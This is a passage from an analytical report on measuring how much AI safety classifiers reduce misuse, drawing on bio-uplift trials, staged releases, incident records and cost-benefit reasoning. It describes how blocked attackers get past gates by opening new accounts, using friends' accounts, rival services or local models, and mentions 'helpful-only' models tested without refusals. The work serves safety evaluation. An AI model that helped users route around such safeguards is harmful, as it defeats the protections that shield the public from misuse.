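The most direct test would randomly assign people to work with the internet alone, a model with the classifier, or the same model without it. The difference in results between the two model groups would estimate how much misuse the classifier prevents, provided that people using the model with the classifier could turn to other tools after a refusal.

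*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports, in a comparison of studies, that Anthropic ran a three-arm trial in 2024 with 30 experts, using both ordinary Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. The trial found no significant uplift, meaning the model didn't clearly improve what people could do, but with so few people it could have missed a large effect. The paper's own three-arm trial, with 527 red teams and 67 specialists, found uplift below its threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological threats, so one average can hide differences between kinds of harm.

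The largest laboratory trial tested models with their safety classifiers off. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading models. Such models had looked strong on written questions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

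Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). If an unguarded model had no effect on these novices' success, even a perfect gate would not have prevented any harm from them. But the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models more than doubling success. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 and 40.4 percent. The trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the rate observed without models.

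Other results point to a modest benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis done afterwards estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

On computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, while the ratio of accuracies is about 3.4. The two results are compatible because someone can find the right answer on a computer and still fail at the lab work. A classifier that blocks answers may therefore prevent more of the harm that can be done entirely on a computer than of the harm that requires lab work.

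*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that finding "no significant difference" is not enough to show that a model is safe. It recommends that researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and then show that the true effect is smaller. If a doubling of success would matter, Hong's trial can't rule that out, because its interval extends beyond 2. The paper also recommends a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. A trial comparing guarded and unguarded models would need about 900 people in each group to have that chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5.5 percent, while Hong's trial had about 76 in each.

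Such trials have other problems besides their size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in the control group may use AI after hours or come across it in search results, which would make a model's effect look smaller. Incentives can also change performance greatly. A more serious problem is that volunteers are not attackers. Hong's participants were mostly undergraduates, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A real attacker could be more persistent, or could be an expert whom a model helps in different ways. A larger trial with the same kind of volunteers would measure the effect on them more precisely, but it would not show how much a model helps attackers.

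### Staged releases and incident records

A staged release can provide evidence from real users. An operator could turn on a new gate for some accounts before others and compare the two groups, or offer a powerful model to vetted users first. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 start conservatively and improve with experience of real use.

The comparison is unreliable if attackers can move between the groups. Someone blocked on one account can open another or use a friend's. Misuse then falls in the guarded group and rises in the unguarded one, so the gate looks effective even if total misuse hasn't changed. Releasing by country or by date makes moving harder, but other differences between the countries or periods may explain the result. Vetted early users create another problem, since they probably include few of the people the gate is meant to stop.

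Incident and enforcement records cover actual harm and actual misusers. But a ban shows that an operator acted against an account, not that the person behind it stopped. Operators could learn more by checking how many banned users return and, with other companies' help, how many appear on rival services. These checks would still miss people who switch to a model on their own computer.

For rare harms, it would take years to tell whether a gate worked, even with perfect records. Suppose an unguarded model would contribute to an average of four serious incidents a year, and a gate halves that to two. The unguarded model would still have about a 24 percent chance of contributing to two or fewer incidents in any given year, so a year with two incidents is weak evidence that the gate worked. Records are much more useful for common harms such as scams, where a similar reduction would involve thousands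 of cases.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Developers can reply that they have to decide anyway. They can't run a trial in which people carry out real attacks, and incident records exist only after incidents have happened. Slower studies also go out of date. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and was published in February 2026, and companies have since replaced the newest models it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, several times.

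The reply is convincing about whether to install a gate. Suppose an unguarded model would cause an expected $1 billion of harm a year, and a gate would cost legitimate users $20 million a year. The gate is worth having if it prevents more than 2 percent of the harm, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the reduction is 45 or 90 percent.

The reply is much weaker as an argument for releasing the model. A 90 percent reduction leaves $100 million of expected harm, while a 45 percent reduction leaves $550 million. If the developer would accept the first risk but not the second, the decision depends on displacement and on how long attackers persist, which a test on simulated prompts doesn't measure.
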